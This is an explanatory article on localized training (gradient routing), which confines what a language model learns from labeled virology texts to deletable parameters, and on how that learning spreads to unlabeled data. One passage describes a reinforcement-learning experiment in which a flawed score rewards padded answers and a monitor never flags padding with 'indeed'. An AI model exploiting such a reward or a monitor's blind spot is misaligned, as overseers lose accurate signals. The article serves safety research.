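# How partial labels of a concept spread to unlabeled related data in localized training

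## What localized training is and why labels are partial

Localized training is a way of training a neural network in which an example's label determines which of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) the example can change. So far, it has mainly been used to remove knowledge. For example, a developer who wants a language model without knowledge of dangerous viruses can direct what the model learns from virology texts into a small set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. But a training corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer will find and label only some of the virology texts. Localized training therefore improves on discarding the labeled texts only if what the model learns from the unlabeled ones also ends up in those parameters, even though the procedure doesn't direct it there. Researchers have been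 studying whether this happens, and why, since 2024.

Localized training is used because most current safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, smaller programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these layers guard against dangerous outputs without changing what the model has stored, and a determined attacker may still get past them.

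### Loss, gradients and masks

A language model learns by predicting text. At every point in a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation that turns the text into these probabilities is called the forward pass. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/2, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 1/100, the loss is about 4.6. A model with low loss on virology papers predicts them well, so researchers use loss as a convenient but fairly rough stand-in for knowledge.

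In the backward pass the computer works back from the loss through the network and finds, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This number is the parameter's gradient. The update then moves the parameter a small step against it:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

If a parameter is at 0.50 and its gradient is −2, raising it lowers the loss, so an update with a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.52. Real optimizers rescale the step but follow the same principle. In ordinary training, every example can move almost every parameter, and knowledge of a subject spreads through the whole network.

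A mask is a set of multipliers for the gradients, usually ones and zeros. Multiplying a parameter's gradient by zero prevents the example from changing that parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) made the mask depend on the example and gave the method its name. In its general form, the method puts a weight on every connection in the network's computation, separately for each example, and setting all the weights to one gives ordinary training. In practice, Cloud and colleagues masked a few layers, mostly with zeros and ones, and typically chose the mask by the broad class an example belonged to. Turner (2024), who supervised the work, described the strategy for an unwanted capability in a short talk also titled *Gradient Routing*: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

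The forward pass stays as it was. Cloud and colleagues get this with one line of code, which replaces a layer's output *a* with

*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

where *m* is the mask and stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the prediction is unchanged, and the gradient passes only where *m* is one. The model predicts with all of its parameters and learns with some of them.

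In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) moved the mask to the parameter gradients. They compute every gradient normally and zero the unwanted ones just before the update. The earlier version blocked the signal at a layer's output, which also distorted the gradients of other parameters and left the weights that carry the layer's result onward free to learn from the example. Zeroing the parameter gradients avoids both problems.

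### One training step, three texts

Suppose the developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of virology. The forget data are all the texts that teach virology, whether or not the developer has found them, and the retain data are everything else. The developer sets aside some of the model's parameters, called the forget region, to delete later. The remaining parameters are the shared region. The forget region can be small. To remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block.

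Three texts now arrive. The first is a paper on how a virus enters a cell, and it carries the label "virology". The second is a magazine profile of a doctor that explains the same mechanism in passing, and nobody has labeled it. The third is a history of railways, which a classifier has confidently marked as harmless. Under Shilov and colleagues' scheme the training program treats them like this:

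| Text | Forward pass | Forget region | Shared region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology paper, labeled | whole network | learns | stays fixed |
| Magazine profile, unlabeled | whole network | learns | learns |
| Railway history, marked retain | forget region off | stays fixed | learns |

When the model trains on the virology paper, it uses all of its general knowledge of English and chemistry to predict the text. The backward pass computes gradients for every parameter, but the mask sets those of the shared region to zero. Training therefore updates only the forget region, so anything new the model learns from the paper has to be stored there.

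The magazine profile goes through ordinary training, in which both regions help make predictions and both can change. If the forget region has already learned from labeled papers how viruses enter cells, it contributes to the prediction, and the model has less left to learn from the profile. If it hasn't, the shared region may well learn the mechanism, and the developer can't delete it from there.

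For the railway history, the program sets the forget region to zero before the forward pass. The shared region then has to predict alone, as it will in the released model. Units that are off pass no signal, so the forget region learns nothing. But if the classifier labels a virology text harmless with high confidence, the forget region is also off for that text, and the shared region must learn all of it. The scheme therefore needs a large middle category for texts of uncertain status. In their biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues put 90 percent of the articles without a biology label into that category and treated only 10 percent as certain retain data.

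When training ends, the developer ablates the forget region by deleting it or setting all its parameters to zero. Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons before training and remove them afterwards. They then train the model for a few steps on retain data, because the removal also does some damage to the model's other abilities. A developer can also keep both the original model and the ablated one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each of four subjects its own region, so a single training run yields 16 possible models. A vetted laboratory could then use a model with virology knowledge while the public uses one without it. The work was a collaboration with Anthropic, which has not applied the method to its production models and is not sure it ever will.

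Researchers use a relearning test to check whether ablation removed the knowledge or only hid it. They train the ablated model further on forget data and measure how much of that data it needs to match the loss of a model trained on everything. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures this in tokens of medical text. If a handful of examples is enough, the ablated model probably still had most of the knowledge.

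Labels can identify sources instead of concepts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of localized training in which each source gets its own pseudo-random set of parameters, computed from the source's identifier. Every document has a source, so every document can have a label. But if several articles contain the same fact, deleting one article's parameters doesn't remove that fact from the model. This works for a publisher who withdraws an article, but not for a developer who wants to remove a whole subject.

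### The comparison with data filtering

The obvious alternative is to remove the labeled forget data before training. Data filtering is simple, and Cloud and colleagues treat it as the gold standard for removal because a model that never saw a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. Its effects can also survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

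When filtering misses a text, such as the magazine profile, the model trains on it as usual, and the developer has no separate region to delete afterwards. Shilov and colleagues measure this problem as leakage, which is how much the shared region learns from unlabeled forget data, as a fraction of what ordinary training would have learned from the same data. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition. In localized training the labels miss the same texts, but leakage can fall towards 0 if the forget region absorbs their content. For removal, this reduction in leakage is the only advantage localized training has over filtering.

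A filter that catches 99 of every 100 texts on a subject can still leave much more than 1 percent of the knowledge in the training data, because the texts repeat one another and the one it misses may cover the main points. Shilov and colleagues worry that this problem gets worse as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example.

### Why developers cannot label everything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the difficulty of filtering large datasets to cost, errors and harm to data quality. Cost contributes to the other two problems because developers can't afford to pay experts to read hundreds of millions of documents, so they rely on keyword lists and small classifiers.

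O'Brien and colleagues built a good example, a two-stage filter for pretraining data. The first stage looks for words from a blocklist, which a language model drew up from some 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Only documents with enough of those words go on to the second stage, a classifier that evaluates their content. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents never reached the classifier, and the filter kept them without further review. As a result, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

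A stricter filter discards more harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Better classifiers would not solve this problem either, because the line between forget and retain data is often unclear. Articles mainly about medicine or chemistry also contain biology. Cloud and colleagues observe that general biological knowledge includes much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon. Two capabilities are entangled in this way when learning one involves learning part of the other. Glarou and Jaggi start from the same problem, that a filtered corpus still contains text from which a model can learn the unwanted subject.

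### Labels missing at random and systematic gaps

The undiscovered share is the fraction of forget data without a forget label. Experiments usually vary this share, but it doesn't show which texts the labels miss, which is at least as important.

Random gaps in labels are easy to produce in an experiment. Using a collection of simple children's stories, Cloud and colleagues defined the forget data as every story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", in the singular or plural. They then withheld the label from a random share of those stories, the undiscovered share *u*. Every forget story therefore has the same chance of a label, 1 − *u*, regardless of its plot, and a plot that is common among the labeled stories will also be common among the unlabeled ones.

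Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, constructed a clear case of the opposite. They trained a small model on simple questions, such as what color a banana is, using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score determines which ones to strengthen. They deliberately made the score give extra points for padding words on questions about color, so "A banana is actually yellow" scored higher than the plain answer. A monitor flagged answers padded with "actually", "exactly" or "quite", but never those padded only with "indeed". The chance of a label therefore depended on the content of the answer. For answers padded only with "indeed", that chance was zero, so running the same monitor for longer would not produce any labeled examples of them.

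O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist leaves the same kind of gap, because a document that explains a hazardous technique in everyday words, without the listed terms, never reaches the classifier.

It matters whether labels are missing at random or systematically. If they are missing at random, the forget region only has to handle new examples of kinds it has already learned, as any trained network does. If the labels leave out a whole kind of example, the region has to generalize to that kind, and its success presumably depends on how much the new kind shares with the labeled ones. "Indeed" is similar to "actually", but a laboratory protocol in plain language may have little in common with the virology papers that a keyword list finds. So a good result with half the labels missing at random tells a developer less than it seems to about a filter that misses 5 percent of the forget data, if that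 5 percent is all of one kind.

Real filters probably fall somewhere in between, catching some kinds of text less often and missing a few kinds entirely. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in one experiment, and they list non-random label errors as a subject for future research.

### The absorption hypothesis

Why would an unlabeled text teach the forget region and spare the shared one? Cloud and colleagues proposed a mechanism, which they call absorption, in three steps:

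1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region builds features there (internal detectors that respond to something in the input) that are useful for a broader task than those examples.
2. These features then take part in the model's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and reduce the error on them.
3. Because the error is already lower, the network does not learn the same features elsewhere.

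They add that the process may also strengthen the features that trigger it. In the virology case, training on labeled papers builds a detector in the forget region for a virus attaching to a cell. The detector also responds to the magazine profile and helps predict its next words, so little error remains to train a separate detector in the shared region.

Any of these steps can fail. The labeled papers may produce detectors so tied to technical vocabulary that they don't respond to magazine text. The detectors may help only slightly, leaving much for the shared region to learn. Or the forget region may be switched off when the model processes the unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues found no spread to unlabeled data in DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own module and uses only one module per layer in a forward pass. That fits their second step, which requires the features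 to be present when the model makes its prediction.

Under a narrower definition, in use since 2025, absorption occurs when a feature that already exists in a model prevents an update from building a second version of it. This definition leaves open where the feature came from and how broad it is. Ward and colleagues instead define absorption by how much an update strengthens existing features in the forget region rather than creating new ones in the shared region.

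These definitions are similar, but an experiment could support one and not another. In the three-step version, the model learns less overall from the unlabeled text because it already predicts that text well. In Ward and colleagues' version, the update may be just as large, but it is divided differently between the two regions. Ward and colleagues use a separate term, inoculation, for the reduction in overall learning.

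Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as a conjecture to explain results they already had. They also use the word for the results themselves, meaning the observation that routing some of the data on a subject seems to localize the subject more generally. Later papers are ambiguous in the same way. The observation could be correct even if the explanation is wrong. Roland and colleagues attribute their success with missing labels to absorption, but they list as a limitation that they don't know whether direct investigation would support this explanation.

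## When labels spread to unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning is a simpler version of this problem and much older than localized training. A program receives a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, and has to infer the missing labels. It doesn't matter where in a network the knowledge is stored. The theory is fairly precise about when the label on one example is evidence about another, and it's hard to see how absorption could work on unlabeled texts if the labeled ones provide no information about them.

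### Label propagation

Zhu and Ghahramani proposed label propagation in 2002. In the description by Bhagat, Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2011), in *Node Classification in Social Networks*, every example is a point in a graph, and the link between two points has a weight that grows with their similarity. A common choice is

weight = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. Two points at a distance of σ have a link of weight 0.61, while at 3σ the weight is only 0.01, so distant points hardly influence each other.

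Each labeled point keeps its value throughout (for example, 1 for virology and 0 for anything else), which is called clamping. Each unlabeled point takes the weighted average of its neighbors' values, and the program repeats this step until the values stop changing.

In a simple example, five points form a row, with equally strong links between neighbors. The first is labeled 1, the last is labeled 0, and the three in the middle start at 0. After one round, the second point is at 0.5 and the other two middle points are still at 0. After three rounds, the middle values are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and they eventually settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

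A formula gives the final values directly:

Y_u = (I − P_uu)⁻¹ P_ul Y_l

Y_l holds the given labels, Y_u holds the values for the unlabeled points, and I is the identity matrix. P_ul and P_uu hold the link weights from each unlabeled point to labeled points and to other unlabeled points, with every weight divided by the total weight of that unlabeled point's links. The value 0.75 is also the probability that a random walk along the links from the second point reaches the end labeled 1 before the end labeled 0.

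Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty showed in 2003 that this solution is a harmonic function, which means that each unlabeled point's value is the weighted average of its neighbors' values. The solution also minimizes the sum, over all links, of the weight times the squared difference between the values at the two ends, so a large difference adds less to the sum across a weak link than across a strong one.

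Cutting the link between the third and fourth points to a tenth of its strength changes the values to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.08. The third point, previously undecided, now clearly belongs with the first. Only the arrangement of the unlabeled points has changed, not the labels, which shows how unlabeled data can help a learner.

If the link disappears and the fifth point has no label, the fourth and fifth points never receive a value. Bhagat and colleagues note that a part of the graph with no labeled points stays unlabeled, no matter how long the program runs. A systematic gap in the labels could produce such a graph if the texts they miss are not closely related to any labeled ones.

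### When unlabeled data help and when they hurt

Label propagation relies on two assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that similar examples usually have the same label. The cluster assumption is that examples form dense groups, each mostly of one class, so the boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples. This claim about the boundary is the most likely to be wrong. Both assumptions concern how labels relate to inputs, so unlabeled data can't confirm them.

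Unlabeled data can make a learner worse if these assumptions are false. Suppose the first four points in the chain are one unit apart and the fifth is 2.37 units beyond the fourth. With σ = 1, the last link is about a tenth as strong as the others. Label propagation gives the three middle points values of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.77, so it puts them all in the first point's class. If the second and third points do belong with the first but the fourth belongs with the fifth, label propagation gets the fourth wrong. A program that used only the two labeled points, and gave each middle point the label of the nearer one, would get all three right, because the fourth point is 3 units from the first and only 2.37 from the fifth.

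Something similar could easily happen with text, which falls into groups by genre and style as well as by subject. A magazine profile that explains how a virus enters a cell may resemble other magazine profiles more than a virology paper. If the developer has marked many of those profiles harmless, label propagation would mark this one harmless too.

### Expansion and self-training

With neural networks, researchers more often use self-training. A first model learns from the labeled examples and predicts labels, called pseudolabels, for the unlabeled ones. A second model, the student, then trains on these pseudolabels. The student often outperforms the first model, even though it could copy or amplify that model's mistakes.

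Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explained this with a condition they call expansion. Two examples, such as photographs, are neighbors if small alterations to each can make them identical. A class expands by a factor *c* if every set of its examples, up to a certain size, has a neighborhood that is at least *c* times as large as the set or covers the whole class. They also assume separation, meaning that few examples have neighbors in another class. Training penalizes the student for giving different answers to slightly altered versions of the same example.

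Suppose the student repeats some of the pseudolabels' mistakes. By expansion, these examples have many neighbors with correct pseudolabels. A student that treats neighbors alike will get those neighbors wrong too, and there it contradicts its training labels. If *c* is large enough, repeating the mistakes costs the student more than correcting them. This gives the bound

student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × pseudolabel error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

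where μ is the small fraction of examples that a slight alteration could carry into another class. If the pseudolabels are wrong for 10 percent of each class, *c* is 6 and μ is negligible, the student's error is at most 4 percent. At *c* = 3 the first factor equals 1 and the bound promises no improvement, so the theorem requires *c* to be above 3.

Expansion is a property of all the examples that could occur. In a training sample, any two images are usually too far apart to count as neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for neighbors among images a generative network could produce, and found correctly classified neighbors for typical misclassified images. Expansion is a weaker condition than ordinary clustering, since two members of a class can be far apart as long as a chain of neighbors connects them.

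If a kind of example has no neighbors in the rest of its class, its neighborhood is no larger than itself, so *c* is 1 and the condition fails. The bound then doesn't show whether the student will classify that kind correctly.

### Learning from crude rules and weaker models

Expansion was designed for pseudolabels that cover every example. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) adapted it to labels that cover only some examples, such as those from a keyword filter. They studied weak supervision, in which simple rules replace hand-made labels. They labeled film reviews as positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and as negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and left the rest unlabeled. The labels are missing systematically, because a review with neither word can never get one.

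Whether a student learns anything about the missing reviews depends on how it represents text. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word its own weight and adds the weights up. It can reproduce the rule perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and everything else zero, and it then has no basis for judging a review with neither word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that places texts of similar meaning close together. The rule stayed the same. These are its errors and the student's, taking the worst of five training runs for the student:

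| True class of the review | Rule's error where it gives a label | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. On the reviews the rule had skipped, the student did much better than guessing in both classes.

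Lang and colleagues call this second effect coverage expansion. They define a review's neighbors as its paraphrases, and their theorem requires that any sizable set of skipped reviews the student might get wrong has enough neighbors among the correctly labeled reviews. If the student gives paraphrases the same answer, its errors on skipped reviews then lead to errors on labeled ones, which training penalizes. To estimate how well this condition holds, they had a language model paraphrase labeled reviews without using either of the two words. The resulting bounds on the student's error for skipped reviews were 37 percent for the negative class and 33 percent for the positive class, while the actual errors were 16 and 29 percent.

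This is the most encouraging result in the field for a developer whose filter has a systematic gap. But it comes from one dataset and one simple rule, and sentiment is an easy case because reviewers who write "incredible" also use many other words of praise, which appear in the reviews that the rule skips. Protocols written in plain language may not share words in this way with the documents that a filter catches.

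The weak labels can also come from a smaller model. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels from the far weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account in which the strong model already has a rough representation of the task from pretraining, and the weak labels only have to pick out the right direction within it. The film reviews fit this account because SentenceBERT had already learned about meaning before the rule was introduced.

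How much the student improves also depends on the kind of error in its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of weak supervisors (sources of imperfect labels) have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. These results cover students whose output depends linearly on the labels, which excludes full training of a neural network. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the undiscovered share alone could predict how well localized training works.

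A student model's improvement over its teacher can also be temporary. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a small convolutional network that learns from a weaker, linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the correction. With too little data, it may overfit and never improve on its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied a still simpler kind of network. They found that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, but that under some conditions the student gains nothing.

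### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

The developer's situation most closely matches positive-unlabeled learning, in which the learner has some confirmed examples of a concept and a large unlabeled set that mixes further examples with everything else. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, faced this problem when extending a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. Biologists had listed thousands of these proteins, but nobody had compiled a list of proteins that play no part in it. A developer with a set of known virology papers and a copy of the web has much the same problem.

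Let *y* = 1 mean that a text *x* is about virology, and *s* = 1 that it has a label. Only virology texts get labels. An ordinary classifier can learn to tell labeled texts from unlabeled ones, which gives an estimate of P(s=1|x). This isn't what the developer wants to know, since many unlabeled texts are also about virology. But suppose every virology text has the same chance *c* of getting a label. To have one, a text must be about virology and must also be among those that the filter catches, so

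P(s=1|x) = *c* × P(y=1|x)

and therefore

P(y=1|x) = P(s=1|x) / *c*

The constant *c* is one minus the undiscovered share. If a fifth of the virology texts have labels and the classifier gives a text a 15 percent chance of being labeled, the chance that the text is about virology is 0.15/0.2, or 75 percent. The developer doesn't need *c* to rank texts, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

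Elkan and Noto estimate *c*, the probability that a positive example is labeled, by averaging the classifier's output over labeled examples it hasn't trained on. They tested this on 500 artificial positive examples and 1,000 negative ones, with 20 percent of the positives labeled. Using 20 labeled examples, they estimated *c* at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. In this test, removing four fifths of the labels at random did little harm.

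### Why the formula fails under a systematic gap

Everything depends on *c* being constant. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that it often isn't. A medical record contains a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor, and that depends on how bad the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic position. They replace *c* with a propensity score *e(x)*, the chance that a positive example with the features *x* gets a label:

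P(s=1|x) = *e(x)* × P(y=1|x)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 virology texts, half are technical and half are in plain language. A filter labels 200 of the technical texts and none of the others, so *e(x)* is 0.4 for technical texts and 0 for plain ones. A good classifier learns these rates and gives plain-language texts a zero chance of being labeled. The formula divides that chance by a constant, which still gives zero, so it classes all 500 plain-language texts as harmless.

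The usual estimate of *c* doesn't reveal the problem either. It averages over the labeled texts, which are all technical, so it gives 0.4 although the true overall rate is 0.2. With *c* at 0.4, every technical text gets a probability of 1 of being virology, and the estimated number of virology texts is 200/0.4 = 500. These figures are consistent with each other, but they leave out half the virology texts.

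More unlabeled data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because the labels depend only on the product of *e(x)* and P(y=1|x). A low value of either one explains an unlabeled case equally well, as *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) observes in a medical setting. Plain-language texts may lack labels because the filter can't catch them or because they aren't about virology, and the data look the same in both cases.

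Bekker and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the chance of a label depends on fewer features than the class does. Each labeled example then counts as 1/*e(x)* positives, so an example from a group with a one in four chance of a label counts as four. Their experiments show that this improves the classifier when the labels are biased. The weighting can correct for kinds of text that a filter catches less often, but not for a kind that it never catches, because that kind has no labeled examples to weight. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether labels are missing at random. Any such test has to assume something about the positive class, because random labeling of a smaller class would also produce the 200 labels in the example.

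A developer can fill the gap by combining several filters if they miss different texts. In weak supervision, researchers often estimate how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree, assuming that their mistakes are independent. But two keyword lists drawn from the same journals will probably both miss the plain-language texts, and their agreement will then make them seem more reliable than they are. Li and Cai prove that comparing supervisors (here, the filters) with each other can't reveal an error they all share. They construct two situations with identical unlabeled data in which opposite choices of supervisor are correct, so only trustworthy labels can settle the choice. The developer therefore needs to pay experts to read a sample of the texts that every filter let through.

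### Where the comparison with localized training breaks down

All these methods produce a label, or the probability of one, for each example. A developer can use them before training starts to make the labels more complete, by running a classifier over the corpus and routing whatever it flags. But absorption concerns the texts that are still unlabeled when training begins.

Localized training never assigns those texts a label. The loss on the magazine profile depends only on how well the whole network predicts the next word, so it is the same whichever region stores the mechanism, as long as the predictions are equally good. In self-training, by contrast, the objective rewards giving neighboring examples the same label, and the theorem of Wei and colleagues describes any classifier that minimizes that objective. Such a theorem cannot show where a network stores what it has learned, because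 two networks with the same loss can store it in different places. The location depends on which parameters the gradients change first during training, and by how much.

Even if a model correctly represents the profile as virology, it might still store a new fact from the profile in the shared region.

Awano and Suzuki's theory comes closest to addressing location. In their model, each task has its own group of neurons, and training on one task leaves the features of the others largely intact if the groups overlap little and the other tasks have enough neurons. However, they assume these groups exist before training begins, whereas localized training has to create them.

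Absorption still depends on the similarity between examples, measured by how much an update on a labeled paper changes the model's error on the profile. This effect depends on the network and the stage of training as well as on the two texts, so distance between the texts is the wrong measure of similarity.

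## How an update on one example changes the model's error on a similar one

A training step on the virology paper can improve the model's predictions on the magazine profile, even though the step doesn't use the profile. For small steps, the improvement is roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two texts' gradients. Most research on how learning carries over between examples either measures this inner product or tries to predict it.

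### The gradient inner-product rule

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on the paper and g_j the gradient of the loss on the profile, each with one entry per parameter. An update on the paper moves the parameters by −η × g_i, where η is the learning rate. For a small move, the loss on the profile changes by its own gradient times the move:

change in loss on j ≈ −η × (g_i · g_j)

The inner product g_i · g_j multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. Learning the paper lowers the loss on the profile if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

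Suppose a network has two parameters, the first in the forget region and the second in the shared region. The paper's gradient is (1, 3) and the profile's is (1, 2), so their inner product is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step on the paper lowers the loss on the profile by about 0.07. In localized training, the mask turns the paper's gradient into (1, 0), and the loss on the profile falls by only about 0.01. Absorption therefore depends on the inner product of the two gradients inside the forget region. Even if two texts have very similar gradients overall, training on one may barely lower the loss on the other if most of the similarity is in parameters that the mask freezes.

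When the model trains on the unlabeled profile itself, both parameters move, and the loss falls by about 0.01 × (1² + 2²) = 0.05. The forget region accounts for 0.01 of this drop and the shared region for 0.04. The shared region contributes more only because its gradient is twice as large.

The rule leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it becomes less accurate for large steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers that rescale each parameter's step weight some parameters more than others in the inner product.

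### The neural tangent kernel

If the network's output is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the output. A step on example *x* then changes the output on another example *x′* by approximately

−η × (output on *x* − target for *x*) × K(*x′*, *x*)

K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the output gradients for the two examples. This form of the rule separates how similarly the network treats the two examples (K) from how wrong it still is on the first (the error).

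*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applied this approach to language models, which output a probability for every possible token. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the change in the log-probabilities as −η × A × K × G. G is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so it shrinks as the model learns the training example. K is again the kernel, now with an entry for each pair of tokens. A adjusts the result for what the model already predicts on the other example.

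Training also changes K, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that K stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with suitable starting values and small learning rates. Such networks never build new features. Learning could still carry over from labeled to unlabeled texts, but they could not build detectors in the forget region, which is the first step of absorption. The fixed-kernel theory therefore probably describes localized pretraining poorly.

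For fine-tuning, Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of examples by how much they influence one another stays about the same. In a test on handwritten digits, the sizes of the influences changed a lot during training, but their ranking became fairly stable after the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data.

### A worked model of absorption

A toy model, not taken from published work, illustrates how these effects add up. Its output is *f* + *r*, where *f* is what the forget region has learned and *r* is what the shared region has learned. The correct output is 1, and both parts start at 0. A fraction *p* of the examples have labels and update only *f*, while the rest update both. Each update adds the learning rate times the remaining error, 1 − *f* − *r*, to each part it changes.

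With a learning rate of 0.1, a labeled example moves *f* to 0.1 and leaves an error of 0.9. An unlabeled example then moves both parts by 0.09. If it had come first, it would have moved *r* by 0.1, so the labeled example has already slightly reduced what the shared region learns. Over many small steps, *f* grows on every example and *r* only on the unlabeled ones, which keeps *r* at 1 − *p* times *f*. Training stops when *f* + *r* = 1, and at that point

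*r* = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

This is what remains after ablation. Data filtering has no *f*, so *r* reaches 1 as long as some unlabeled examples are left.

In real networks, stronger features often grow faster. If a feature's strength is the product of two weights in successive layers, the gradient of each weight has the other as a factor, so a weak feature grows slowly. We can imitate this by starting each part at 0.01 and making it grow at a rate proportional to its size. With half the examples labeled, *f* then grows about 90-fold, while *r* grows only by the square root of that, about 9.5-fold.

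| Labeled share *p* | Shared part under filtering | Shared part, simple version | Shared part, growth in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.016 |

In the last column, a small early lead has become a large one. This may be how a forget region could come to represent most of a concept even when the labels are incomplete.

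All the examples in this model are identical, but the paper and the profile are only similar. Suppose their gradients have length 1 and cosine similarity *c*, and training fits *f* to the paper first. Then *f* already outputs *c* on the profile, leaving an error of 1 − *c*. Training on the profile splits this error equally between the two parts, so the shared part learns (1 − *c*)/2. This is 0.05 for a close neighbor with *c* = 0.9 and 0.40 for a distant one with *c* = 0.2. At *c* = −0.2 it is 0.60, which is worse than having no labels.

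The outcome also depends on the order of training. If the model fits the profile before it is trained on the paper, the shared part learns 0.50 regardless of the similarity. A real corpus mixes labeled and unlabeled texts from the beginning, so the outcome should fall between these cases.

### Why experiments need a control without routing

In the first row of the table, half of the learning goes to *f* even though there are no labels. This split comes from giving the two parts equal learning rates. If *r* learned nine times as fast as *f*, *r* would end up with 0.90 instead of 0.50.

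If deleting the forget region raises the loss on forget data, an experimenter can't attribute the whole rise to the labels, because deleting part of an ordinary network also does damage. The right comparison is to delete the same extra parameters from an otherwise identical network trained without routing. Cloud and colleagues ran this control in their experiment on children's stories, and deleting the extra neurons had a negligible effect on the loss.

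The equal split is also unrealistic because forget regions are usually small. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, the region held one in 64 of the hidden units. If each part of the simple model learned at a speed proportional to its number of units, the shared part would end up with 0.98 without labels and 0.97 with half the examples labeled, so the labels would hardly matter. But if *f* has already learned the paper before the profile arrives, the shared part learns only about 0.10 at *c* = 0.9, even with a region this small. An even division of each update wouldn't be enough for small forget regions to absorb much from unlabeled text, so if they do, it is probably because they have already reduced the error on it or because their features grow faster.

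### Local elasticity

Whether real networks behave like the model with a high *c* or a low one is an empirical question. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, proposed that a step on one example mainly affects predictions on similar examples, and that the effect fades gradually with distance. They call this local elasticity and measure it with a ratio:

change in the prediction on *x′* / change in the prediction on *x*, after a step on *x*

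The experiments used small networks trained to separate two classes of points on curved surfaces. On a wavy ring, the correlation between this ratio and the distance along the surface was −0.97, compared with −0.48 for a network of the same size without nonlinear units. On a second surface, shaped like a folded box, the correlation was −0.92 with nonlinear units and −0.14 without them.

He and Su explain the difference with a two-layer network whose units are either on or off for a given input. In the linear network, the ratio depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, while in the nonlinear one the ratio is also multiplied by the fraction of the units active on *x* that are also active on *x′*. If that fraction is a tenth, the carry-over falls by nine tenths. This resembles the second step of absorption, where a detector can help predict the magazine profile only if it responds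 to the profile.

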